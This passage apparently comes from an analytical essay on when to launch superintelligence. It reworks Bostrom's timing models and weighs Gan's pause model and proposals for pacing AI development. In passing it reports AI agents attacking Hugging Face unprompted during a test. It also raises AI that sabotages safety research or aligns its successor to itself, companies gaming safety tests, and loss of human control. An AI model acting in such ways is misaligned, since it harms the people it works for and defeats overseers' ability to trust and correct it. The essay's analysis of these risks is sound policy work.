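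### How much do the exact numbers matter?

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In the 20% case, for example, launching immediately gives people an average of 1,120 more years, waiting eight months gives them 1,121, and waiting two years gives them 1,118. Because these averages are so close, a small change in the inputs can move the best date by years. A reader calculated that even an 11-year wait would lower the average by only about 10%, to 1,008 years.

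Several readers complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it somewhat was. A higher number makes little difference. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the best wait in the 20% case would fall only from eight months to five.

The best wait is much longer if superintelligence adds far fewer years of life. Bostrom doesn't apply his timing formula to the case where it adds only 20 years, but this can be done by setting *m*<sub>1</sub> to 1/60. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then about 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. The wait is longer because people gain much less from a successful launch but lose just as much from a failed one. The argument for launching within months therefore requires more than good medicine, such as a treatment for ageing or something else that makes life after the launch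 far better.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, which he calls medium. This is a pure time preference, meaning that people care less about a year of life simply because it comes later. At 3%, a year of life counts half as much if it is 23 years away and about 5% as much if it is a century away.

After discounting, most of the 1,400 years that people have with superintelligence count for very little because they are so distant. Those years are worth about 33, and the 40 years that people have without superintelligence are worth about 18. A successful launch therefore makes people's future less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97% to about 44%.

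In the timing formula, the discount rate *ρ* (rho) joins the other rates in the numerator:

*t*∗ = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *ρ* + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

The optimal wait is longer when the discount rate is higher. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years at a discount rate of 3%, and to 3.8 years at 5%.

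It isn't obvious that people should discount their own lives this way. At a 3% annual discount rate, a 40-year-old would count a year of life at 70 as worth about 40% of a year now. The undiscounted results are more suitable for someone who thinks both years matter equally.

Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. Bostrom accounts for this with quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is. If life after the launch is twice as good, people lose more by waiting. A higher discount rate can then shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want to reach the good years sooner. With life twice as good and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%.

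Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people facing that 50% risk would still do best to wait about three and a half years, at a 3% discount rate. They would care about almost nothing except reaching that better life, and launching too early could prevent that.

Finally, Bostrom accounts for people's reluctance to risk their lives. The models so far treat a life that is twice as long as exactly twice as good, which implies that people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom recognises that few would, so he adds diminishing marginal utility in years of life, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from studies in health economics. (Jones's γ measures the curvature for income instead.) Doubling the length of a life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable.

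The table adds these complications one at a time. The figures in the last three rows come from Bostrom's own tables.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 31 years |
| Add 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 93 years |
| Also make life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 44 years |
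| Also add caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 46 years |

The last row assumes people are only mildly cautious. With a curvature of 0.26, they would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death if survival doubled the total value of their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that too. In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Haggstrom guesses that an average person would think it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, and people often give odd answers to questions about such remote possibilities. But if he is even roughly right, Bostrom's cautious case isn't nearly cautious enough, and the best waits would be longer.

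### What if the risk is as high as supporters of a ban think?

Yudkowsky and Soares might put the probability of catastrophe at 95% or more and expect slow progress in making superintelligence safe. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 93 years at a 3% discount rate. If it starts at 99%, the best wait is 97 years. If there is no progress, people should never launch.

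These results depend heavily on discounting. Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's result that launching immediately is sometimes best even at a 95% risk. This happens in the basic model when research makes no progress, because 95% is just below the 97% cut-off. Discounting at 3% lowers the cut-off to 44% and changes the answer from "now" to "never". The model is a poor guide to such cases because a debatable assumption about time preference can reverse its answer.

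Bostrom's conclusion that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high" is true when the risk falls by 10% a year or more. But at his medium discount rate of 3%, with the risk falling by 1% a year, the best wait is 29 years even if the risk starts at 50%. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, could cite this result in support.

A 93-year wait is best in this model even though the model counts only people now alive, almost all of whom would be dead before the launch. This is because launching today would give them an average of only 1.6 years after discounting, compared with about 18 if nobody ever launched. By year 93, the risk would have fallen to about 37%, and launching would be a reasonable gamble for the few still alive. But because they would be so few and their gains so heavily discounted, the launch would add only about five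 days per person to the value of never launching. On these assumptions, a 93-year ban and a permanent ban are almost equally good for people now alive.

More optimistic inputs shorten the wait a lot. It falls to 44 years if life after the launch is twice as good, and to 17 years if life is ten times as good or if the risk drops by 10% a year instead of 1%. Someone could accept Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of today's risk and still reject a ban of unlimited duration if they expected research to go reasonably well.

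Safety progress might also come in a sudden jump. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to help humanity develop superintelligence safely. Suppose the risk stayed at 95% for the 30 years this took, then fell to 10%. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting until then to launch would give people now alive an average of about 616 more years, compared with 70 from launching today. Even someone who cares only about people now alive should strongly prefer to wait, if they believe such a large improvement would come.

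### Does the model use the right death rate?

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is much too high for a short delay. With 8.2 billion people, it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. Statistics Times puts the actual number at about 63 million, or 0.77% of the population. The model therefore overstates deaths during the first year of waiting by more than a factor of three.

Bostrom chose a constant yearly death rate of 2.5% because it gives people an average of 40 more years. The average is reasonable, but the risk of dying is not constant. A yearly risk of 2.5% is about what a 70-year-old faces. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged, so their risk is low for the next few years and rises steeply as they get older.

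The simplest correction is to replace 2.5% with 0.77% in the formula. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait then rises from eight months to about 11 years.

That correction goes a little too far, because people now alive will age during the delay and die at a higher rate. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2026) notes that crude death rates such as the 0.77% figure are not adjusted for age, so an older population has a higher rate even if people are equally healthy at each age. The current rate also includes babies who die soon after birth, but a model that covers only people alive at the start leaves out those born during the delay.

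A better calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, tracks each age group separately. It uses rounded worldwide death rates, from about 0.1% a year for people in their early twenties to 2% in their late sixties and 8–9% in their early eighties, scaled to match the total number of deaths today. With these rates, the yearly death rate among people now alive starts at about 0.7% and rises to about 1% after ten years and about 1.3% after 20. Everything else follows Bostrom's models. The results are approximate, and his original figures are in brackets.

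| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9 years (8 months) | 16 years (9.4 years) | 37 years (31 years) |
| Add 3% discounting | 11 years (2.6 years) | 18 years (11.3 years) | 60 years (93 years) |
| Also make life twice as good | 2 years (launch now) | 10 years (6.7 years) | 44 years (44 years) |

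The correction matters most in the 20% case, probably the most relevant one for people who accept mainstream estimates of the risk. Waiting nine years would give people an average of about 1,200 more years of life, compared with 1,120 from an immediate launch. Even a 20-year wait would do slightly better than launching immediately. This seriously weakens the argument from Bostrom's basic model that a 20% risk justifies only a few months' delay.

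The effect is smaller if life after the launch is twice as good. People who wait then lose a year of better life as well as risking death, and the correction changes only the risk of death. For very long delays, the correction shortens the best wait instead. A constant death rate of 2.5% would leave about 10% of today's population alive after 93 years, but in reality almost everyone would have died by then. With realistic death rates, the best wait in that case falls to about 60 years.

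Some of Bostrom's results still hold. In the basic model, people should launch immediately if the risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year. They should also launch immediately if the risk is 20% and falls by only 1% a year, because such slow progress doesn't justify even the smaller number of deaths from waiting.

Separating people by age also shows how much their interests differ. If launching now carries a 20% risk, and that risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about five months for a 70-year-old, nine years for a 50-year-old and 23 years for a 20-year-old. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch. His constant death rate hides the size of the conflict because it gives everyone a 70-year-old's risk of dying.

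### How reliable are the longer waits?

The longer waits depend on the risk falling by 10% every year for a decade or more. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since they would need to know the probability of catastrophe both this year and next. A ban might speed up progress by giving researchers more time before the launch, or slow it down by stopping them from studying the most advanced systems. Bostrom doubts that progress would be steady, and in his more detailed model it is fastest just after AGI arrives.

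Uncertainty about how fast the risk falls matters more than the choice of death rate. With realistic death rates and a starting risk of 20%, the best wait in the basic model is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, nine years if it falls by 10%, and about four years if it falls by 50%. Two people who agree on today's risk, on how long superintelligence would let people live, and on how much to value the future could therefore still disagree about whether to wait at all, because they expect the risk to fall at different rates.

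The recalculation also holds death rates at each age constant. If ordinary medicine keeps improving, fewer people will die during a delay, and the best wait will be longer. But current death rates leave out rare disasters, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that could kill a large share of humanity. If these added 0.5 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk of death, and superintelligence would remove that added risk, the best wait in the 20% case would fall from nine years to about six.

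## Is a world without superintelligence getting safer or more dangerous?

If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation during a ban, waiting is risky too. A superintelligence that people could control might prevent such disasters, so the objection to a ban is stronger if the world is more dangerous without superintelligence.

Delaying superintelligence affects two kinds of risk. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. Nuclear war is a state risk because it could happen in any year that countries keep large arsenals. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from making a change. Launching superintelligence is a transition risk because most of the danger comes at the launch or soon after, however long people waited beforehand. Delay gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, but it exposes everyone to the state risks for longer.

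### How much background danger would justify an early launch?

A small change to Bostrom's timing formula answers this. Instead of counting years of life, count only whether humanity survives, and replace the yearly death rate with *h*, the chance per year that something other than superintelligence wipes humanity out. As before, *p* is the risk of launching and *r* is the rate at which research lowers it. Another year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by about *r* × *p*. But there is a chance *h* that humanity doesn't last the year, which would throw away the 1 − *p* chance of success it already had. The best time to launch is when these are equal:

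*r* × *p* = *h* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

People should wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing each year by a percentage larger than the annual background hazard.

Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. In the first year, research raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. That is about 25 times the background hazard, so waiting is worthwhile. It stays worthwhile until the launch risk falls to 0.9%, which takes 29 years. Humanity's chance of surviving is 80% if it launches today and 96% if it waits those 29 years, after allowing for a 3% chance of some other disaster during the wait.

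In this example, an immediate launch is best only if the background hazard exceeds about 2.5% a year. At that rate, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 30 years. But if research lowers the launch risk by only 1% a year, a background hazard of 0.25% a year is enough.

Under the formula, a permanent ban is never the best choice, no matter how dangerous the launch is, because any constant hazard eventually kills everyone. The formula also assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove every other danger. If it removed only some, there would be less reason to hurry.

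A government might use a higher *h* than humanity should, because it fears its own destruction as well as everyone's. If it saw a 1% chance each year that a rival would destroy it, it would launch even at a risk of nearly 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could then make the world less safe, because that government might launch when humanity would do better to wait.

### How large are the other dangers?

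In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese compared AI with other threats, using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or something equally final) over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Natural disasters and natural pandemics added much less. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, which is roughly 300 times the combined yearly risk from the other threats.

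Ord's estimates for newer technologies were far higher: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Together they give a risk of about 8% over the century, compared with 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that hastening superintelligence could lower total risk if these other dangers were greater than the danger from AI, or were growing.

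Those totals matter for a permanent ban, but they are a poor guide to the risk of a short delay. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the one-point reduction in risk that McAleese expected from each year of safety research. His estimate is only a guess, based on the assumption that the risk would be 50% if superintelligence launched in 2022 and would fall steadily to almost nothing over 50 years. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% would probably be harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

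The other dangers may not arrive evenly either. If a cheap way to make pandemic viruses is coming in 2035, superintelligence in 2034 might get defences ready in time, but in 2036 it would be too late. An early essay, *Differential technological development*, applied a simple model to a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce overall exposure to the worst of those risks. But the participants had put the chance of extinction this century at 19%, with AI responsible for only about five percentage points. Anyone who now thinks AI is the largest danger would get a different answer from the same model.

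Later estimates of the other dangers are mostly lower than Ord's. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median specialist gave a 0.55% chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100, and 1% for engineered pathogens. Together, these come to about 0.02% a year. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 0.07% and 0.01%. Part of the gap arises because these figures cover only extinction, while Ord's also include a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

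The table shows the best wait for different background hazards if the launch risk starts at 20%.

| Background hazard per year | Roughly whose estimate | Launch risk falls 10% a year | Launch risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | McAleese's total for state risks | 62 years | 420 years |
| 0.02% | Specialists in the 2022 tournament | 44 years | 230 years |
| 0.1% | Ord's total for new technologies | 29 years | 79 years |
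| 1% | No one cited here | 8 years | Launch now |

These estimates leave out ordinary deaths, so they give longer waits than Bostrom's models. On these estimates, background danger alone is a weak reason to launch superintelligence within the next few years.

Misuse of existing AI could change that. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. Their median estimate was 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. The institute reported that one model, OpenAI's o3, had already done so. An epidemic on that scale is far from extinction, but a fivefold increase suggests that the world could become much more dangerous during a ban that left existing models in use. The specialists also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening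 of DNA orders, neither of which needs superintelligence, would bring the figure back down to about 0.4%.

### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general case against slowing down. In the abstract of their paper's December 2025 version, they write that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They give two main reasons.

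One argument is that faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose the next stage of development carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and would take a century at the present pace. The total risk is about 10%. At twice the pace, the stage takes 50 years and the risk is about 5%. If later technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace. If it does become safe, getting there faster lowers the total risk. Stopping permanently is the worst choice, because people then face the same hazard every year forever.

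The second reason is that richer societies should be willing to pay more for safety, since extra consumption is worth less to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. The planner gives up little at first, and the hazard rises with technology, but later gives up a great deal, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution.

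The result depends on γ, the curvature parameter from Jones's models. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, even the best policy only postpones catastrophe.

In the main simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard today is 0.1%. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. If all technology advanced by ten years overnight, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

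That is a small gain for ten years of progress. Delaying all progress by one year would add roughly 0.07 percentage points to the risk. Even if superintelligence would speed up technology tenfold, launching it a year later adds only about one more year at today's level of danger. On these numbers, a delay that lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point would be well worth it. The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban, which could leave people in danger for centuries.

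### What if speed itself is the danger?

In the discussion so far, the hazard has depended only on how advanced technology is. It might also depend on how fast people develop it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples are doing research in a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown.

If each such experiment carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total risk, because people run the same experiments sooner. Speed increases the total risk when the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with speed. For example, if the yearly danger rises with the square of the speed, developing the same technologies twice as fast brings four times the danger per year for half as many years, which doubles the total. The danger from AI could easily rise more than proportionally if developers in a hurry skip tests or have no time to learn from one system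 before they build the next.

In that case slowing down helps, but only up to a point. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes the paper's conclusion that the safest growth rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk. That rate may still be well below today's. Suppose existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, while new development adds 0.4% at the present speed and rises with the square of the speed. Total risk is then lowest at half the present speed. Slowing to a quarter of the present speed would be as dangerous as not slowing at all, because people would be exposed to the existing hazard for much longer.

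Estimates differ on how much of the danger comes from new development. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner presented his first draft, Trammell guessed that halting growth would lower the current hazard only from about 1% a century to 0.8%, since most of it comes from things like existing nuclear weapons. Another commenter started from Ord's estimate of about 19% for human-made risks over the next century, and thought that halting growth might cut it to between 0.3% and 4%. The two estimates are compatible because Trammell was describing the current hazard, while the commenter was including technologies that don't exist yet. If both are right, most of this century's danger comes from technologies not yet invented.

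Faster development is less harmful if a planner responds well to danger, because the added speed justifies more safety spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

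### Would governments buy the safety?

Carl Shulman, quoted by another reader under leopold's post, mainly criticized the 2019 draft for treating the world as if one sensible planner ran it. Such a planner would have no nuclear arsenals and would have stopped Covid-19 early. A real government gets only a fraction of the benefit when it reduces a global risk, and it may take risks because it fears falling behind a rival. Shulman argued that getting richer does not remove that fear.

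This seems right about arms races, and the newer versions still assume a single planner. In the comments on *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the early draft, one commenter replied to Shulman that short-sightedness matters more than rivalry. If the United States cared about the whole world equally, it might pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce existential risk, but if it cared about the distant future as much as the present, it would pay many times more than that. Shulman answered that patience also raises the stakes of a conflict. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists favoured a preventive war because they feared permanent totalitarian rule.

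*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the effect of extra resources depends on competition. In its model of a race between firms, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether resources are above or below a certain level.

If the hazard won't start to fall for 25 years and superintelligence arrives in five, people will take the largest risk before they are rich enough to insist on the precautions. A commenter on leopold's post similarly argued that if AI comes early enough, the long-run benefits of faster growth may never arrive.

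Safety may also depend more on how much time has passed than on wealth or technology. Treaties, for example, take years to negotiate however fast computers improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while technology speeds up. In that example, the acceleration reduces humanity's chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero.

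### Does any of this apply to banning one technology?

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that someone who cares only about reducing existential risk should prefer faster AI development if AI will speed up all areas of technology, danger doesn't rise much more than proportionally with speed, and policymakers will balance safety against consumption well. They add that this conclusion "has no bearing" on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development or how strictly to regulate the use of AI.

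A ban on superintelligence alone is mostly the kind of targeted measure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner set aside. Their model covers the speed of technology in general, while such a ban would stop only the part its supporters think most dangerous. They note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more against pandemics than changing the speed of all research. They also count bans on risky production processes among the safety measures that a richer society should adopt.

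A ban isn't perfectly targeted, because superintelligence might speed up all other technology, including vaccines and other defences, and a ban would give up that acceleration. But technology would still advance at its ordinary pace, so a ban would not bring the complete stagnation that makes catastrophe inevitable in the model.

A broad ban is more vulnerable to the argument. The computing limit that Scher and colleagues propose would also hold back general-purpose AI that could help researchers detect outbreaks or design vaccines. If the limit did little to slow people engineering pathogens by other means, it would protect the world from superintelligence but leave it exposed to those pathogens for longer.

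## Is a pause worth more early or late in development?

The basic timing formula assumes that research makes the launch safer at a steady rate. If the rate changes as AI develops, a year's pause could be worth much more at one stage than at another. A ban that starts now puts the pause early in development. The alternative is to keep developing and stop just before the most dangerous step, which risks stopping too late.

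### The case for a late pause

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once AGI exists but before anyone has deployed it widely. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it in closed environments, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow again.

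In his multiphase model, the probability of catastrophe falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI arrives. After that, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year from then on. With the 5% figure, a 20% risk at the arrival of AGI drops to about 14% after 3.6 months, 10% after 1.3 years and 8% after 6.3 years.

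The table gives two of his eight scenarios. It shows the best length of pause after AGI arrives.

| When AGI arrives | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In ten years, with the risk falling 5% a year until then | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same lengths keep recurring because people stop waiting when a fast phase of research ends.

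The model uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, which is about three times too high for a short delay. With a more realistic rate of 0.8%, the basic formula still gives a pause of 1.3 years for a 20% risk if AGI arrives now. For a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. So at moderate risk, the case for a short late pause still holds after a correction that badly weakened his case for launching within months.

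Bostrom then also lets people choose how quickly to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally arrive in ten years and the risk today is 20%. The best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but it doesn't hold at every level of risk. If the risk starts at 95%, the best launch date in the same scenario is ten years away.

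Nobody can choose to have AGI tomorrow, but the result explains why he objects to slowing down early. A year of delay before AGI leads to as many deaths as a year of delay after it, and in his model it improves safety less than the first year or so of delay after AGI arrives.

### Letting tests decide

In the model so far, people know how risky the system is. Bostrom also considers a version in which they don't. When AGI arrives, its risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a new safety test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth.

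People then do better to launch once the results look good enough than to fix a launch date in advance. If AGI arrives now and the middle phase of research lowers the risk by 5% a year, the pause under this rule lasts 1.4 years on average when the system's risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years when it was 99%.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In that scenario, they raise the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year during the middle phase, tests cut the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still gain overall, because they no longer hold back safe systems for as long as dangerous ones.

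These are very high risks to accept after passing a series of tests. They are this high partly because Bostrom counts only people now alive and assumes they will live very long lives if the launch succeeds, and partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive; better tests would be worth more.

This favours a law that ends the pause when a condition is met rather than on a fixed date, provided that officials would act on the test results. Under such a law, however, a company could get a dangerous system released by gaming the tests.

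### The case for pausing earlier

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, comes closer to giving the opposite advice. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep to both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. The deadline limits how many months late any level of capability may arrive, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which might or might not kill everyone.

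The scenario runs from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative numbers from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Gan added the assumption about the last three months.

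Gan allows 12 months of delay and sets the ceiling at roughly 5% a month. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all the lab's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

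That is a minimum, because the lab also needs computing power to develop AI. Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay" to deal with this:

1. For 12 months the lab stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. Meanwhile, its computing power quadruples.
2. It then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. Because it has four times as many chips, this takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Everything else goes to safety research.

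Both promises hold if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the scenario. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at 69% productivity and 2% at the scenario's productivity, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If a regulator could be sure that productivity would be at least as high as in the scenario, it could use a version with 7.5 months of learning. Customers would then lose only 4.1% of that value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

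A lab that stayed at the monthly risk ceiling for all 30 months would still face a 77% total risk. The learn-then-replay policy has a much lower total risk because it stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan also reports a much smaller benefit for a pause in which safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, and one that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

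The early pause still helps a little because the lab's computing power keeps growing during it, so the lab spends less time in the later, more dangerous stages once development resumes. After month 12.8, the lab's current model is so dangerous that the harm from keeping it in use for another year outweighs the benefit of finishing faster.

If the lab moves the computing it uses for development into safety research, and that research works as well as the scenario assumes, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 60 percentage points, from 75% to 15%. Citing 4.7 points as the value of a pause leaves out the gain from moving that computing into safety research, which is the main reason to pause.

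### Why the two models disagree

In Bostrom's model, almost all the danger from AI comes at the launch, so people can keep a finished AGI in the laboratory for a year at little extra risk. He also considers a case where the ordinary death rate doubles once AGI exists, in which the best pause for a 20% risk would be about seven months. Gan counts the danger of running the AI, including during the pause, so a year's pause late in development means spending that year with a system that could escape control at any time.

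Gan's assumption looks more plausible after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The agents were far too weak to threaten humanity, but the incident shows that a system can do damage before its developer releases it.

The models also differ on when researchers learn most. Gan's main scenario has no burst of progress, and everything researchers learn from early models still protects people from later ones. Gan also tests a scenario where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and the best time to pause is still the start. If half of what researchers learn also becomes useless along the way, the best time moves to month 9.2, but waiting adds only about three points to the fall in risk.

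"Early" means different things in the two papers, however. Gan measures time from the point when AI can already do all software engineering, which Bostrom might place near the end of his first phase. A pause at that point could therefore be early for Gan but fairly late for Bostrom. Gan's results don't support using a single year's pause on much weaker systems.

A bigger difference is how much a year of research achieves. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause with extra safety research lowers all later danger by 89%, while the first year of Bostrom's burst lowers it by 43%. Gan's figure is high because it rests on the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as equivalent to a year's pause with ordinary safety work, then assumes that more computing power would speed the work up.

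The table shows results from Gan's model at different rates, assuming that the pause comes at the start and that development then resumes at its original pace.

| How much a year's pause lowers later danger | Final risk, if it would have been 75% | Final risk, if it would have been 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (Gan's scenario) | 15% | 1.2% |
| 43% (first year of Bostrom's burst) | 56% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 72% | 9.2% |
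| Nothing | 76% | 10.2% |

Using the middle estimate of lives lost, a one-year pause is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.2 percentage points. The threshold rises to about 1.2 points after adding ten years of lost income, assuming superintelligence would have raised growth from 3% to 10%. If loss of control would kill everyone and has a 75% chance of happening, research that cuts that risk by only a tenth lowers it by 7.5 points, so the pause is easily worth it. If the chance is 10%, the same research lowers it by only 1 point, which is not enough, but the pause is still worth it with the burst of safety progress Bostrom describes.

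### What is known about the productivity of safety research?

Nobody has made a measurement that shows which row of the table is right. In 2026, people have mostly argued about whether the research is getting easier.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause is worth more later in development. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

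This supports Bostrom's view that time becomes more valuable as systems improve. But it is one person's judgment, and Amodei runs a company that a short slowdown would hurt much less than a long ban. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that a year or two would be enough, even if AI speeds up the research.

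The burst of safety progress Bostrom describes depends partly on AGI helping with the research, but AI Futures Project expects that AI will at some point be able to sabotage AI research and align the next model to itself. Hidden sabotage would be worse than slow progress, because researchers might launch a system believing the safety work was done.

Amodei's argument is a good reason to pause when systems are at least as capable as today's, rather than at the much weaker level of 2023. It doesn't show that researchers could remove 89% of the danger in a year, and planning on that would be reckless.

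### Slowing down instead of stopping

Several proposals try to gain time for safety without a full halt. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. AI Futures Project describes four ways to do it within one country:

- Stop improving the most advanced models, for instance by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
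- Reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research.
- Let companies use only older models, perhaps ones at least nine months old, to automate AI research.
- Cap each company's risk, for example at 1% a month, and have outside assessors estimate it.

Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The group would therefore require companies to publish their safety research, so a company that labeled capabilities work as safety research would pay for the work and then have to share the results with its competitors.

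AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap, if assessors can estimate risk well, because it would slow companies most near the end of development. The danger is greater then, and the group expects smarter AI to be more useful for safety research. Fixed shares of computing power would add most of the extra time earlier, when models are weaker. So the group that supplied Gan's numbers disagrees with the main scenario about which months are most valuable. The group acknowledges that a cap on estimated risk also gives companies a strong reason to pressure the assessors.

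In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wildly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. At the fastest rate in Bostrom's model, 12 weeks of safety research would lower a 20% risk to about 15%. That reduction is worth having, but nobody knows whether the research would go that fast.

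### What happens when a pause ends?

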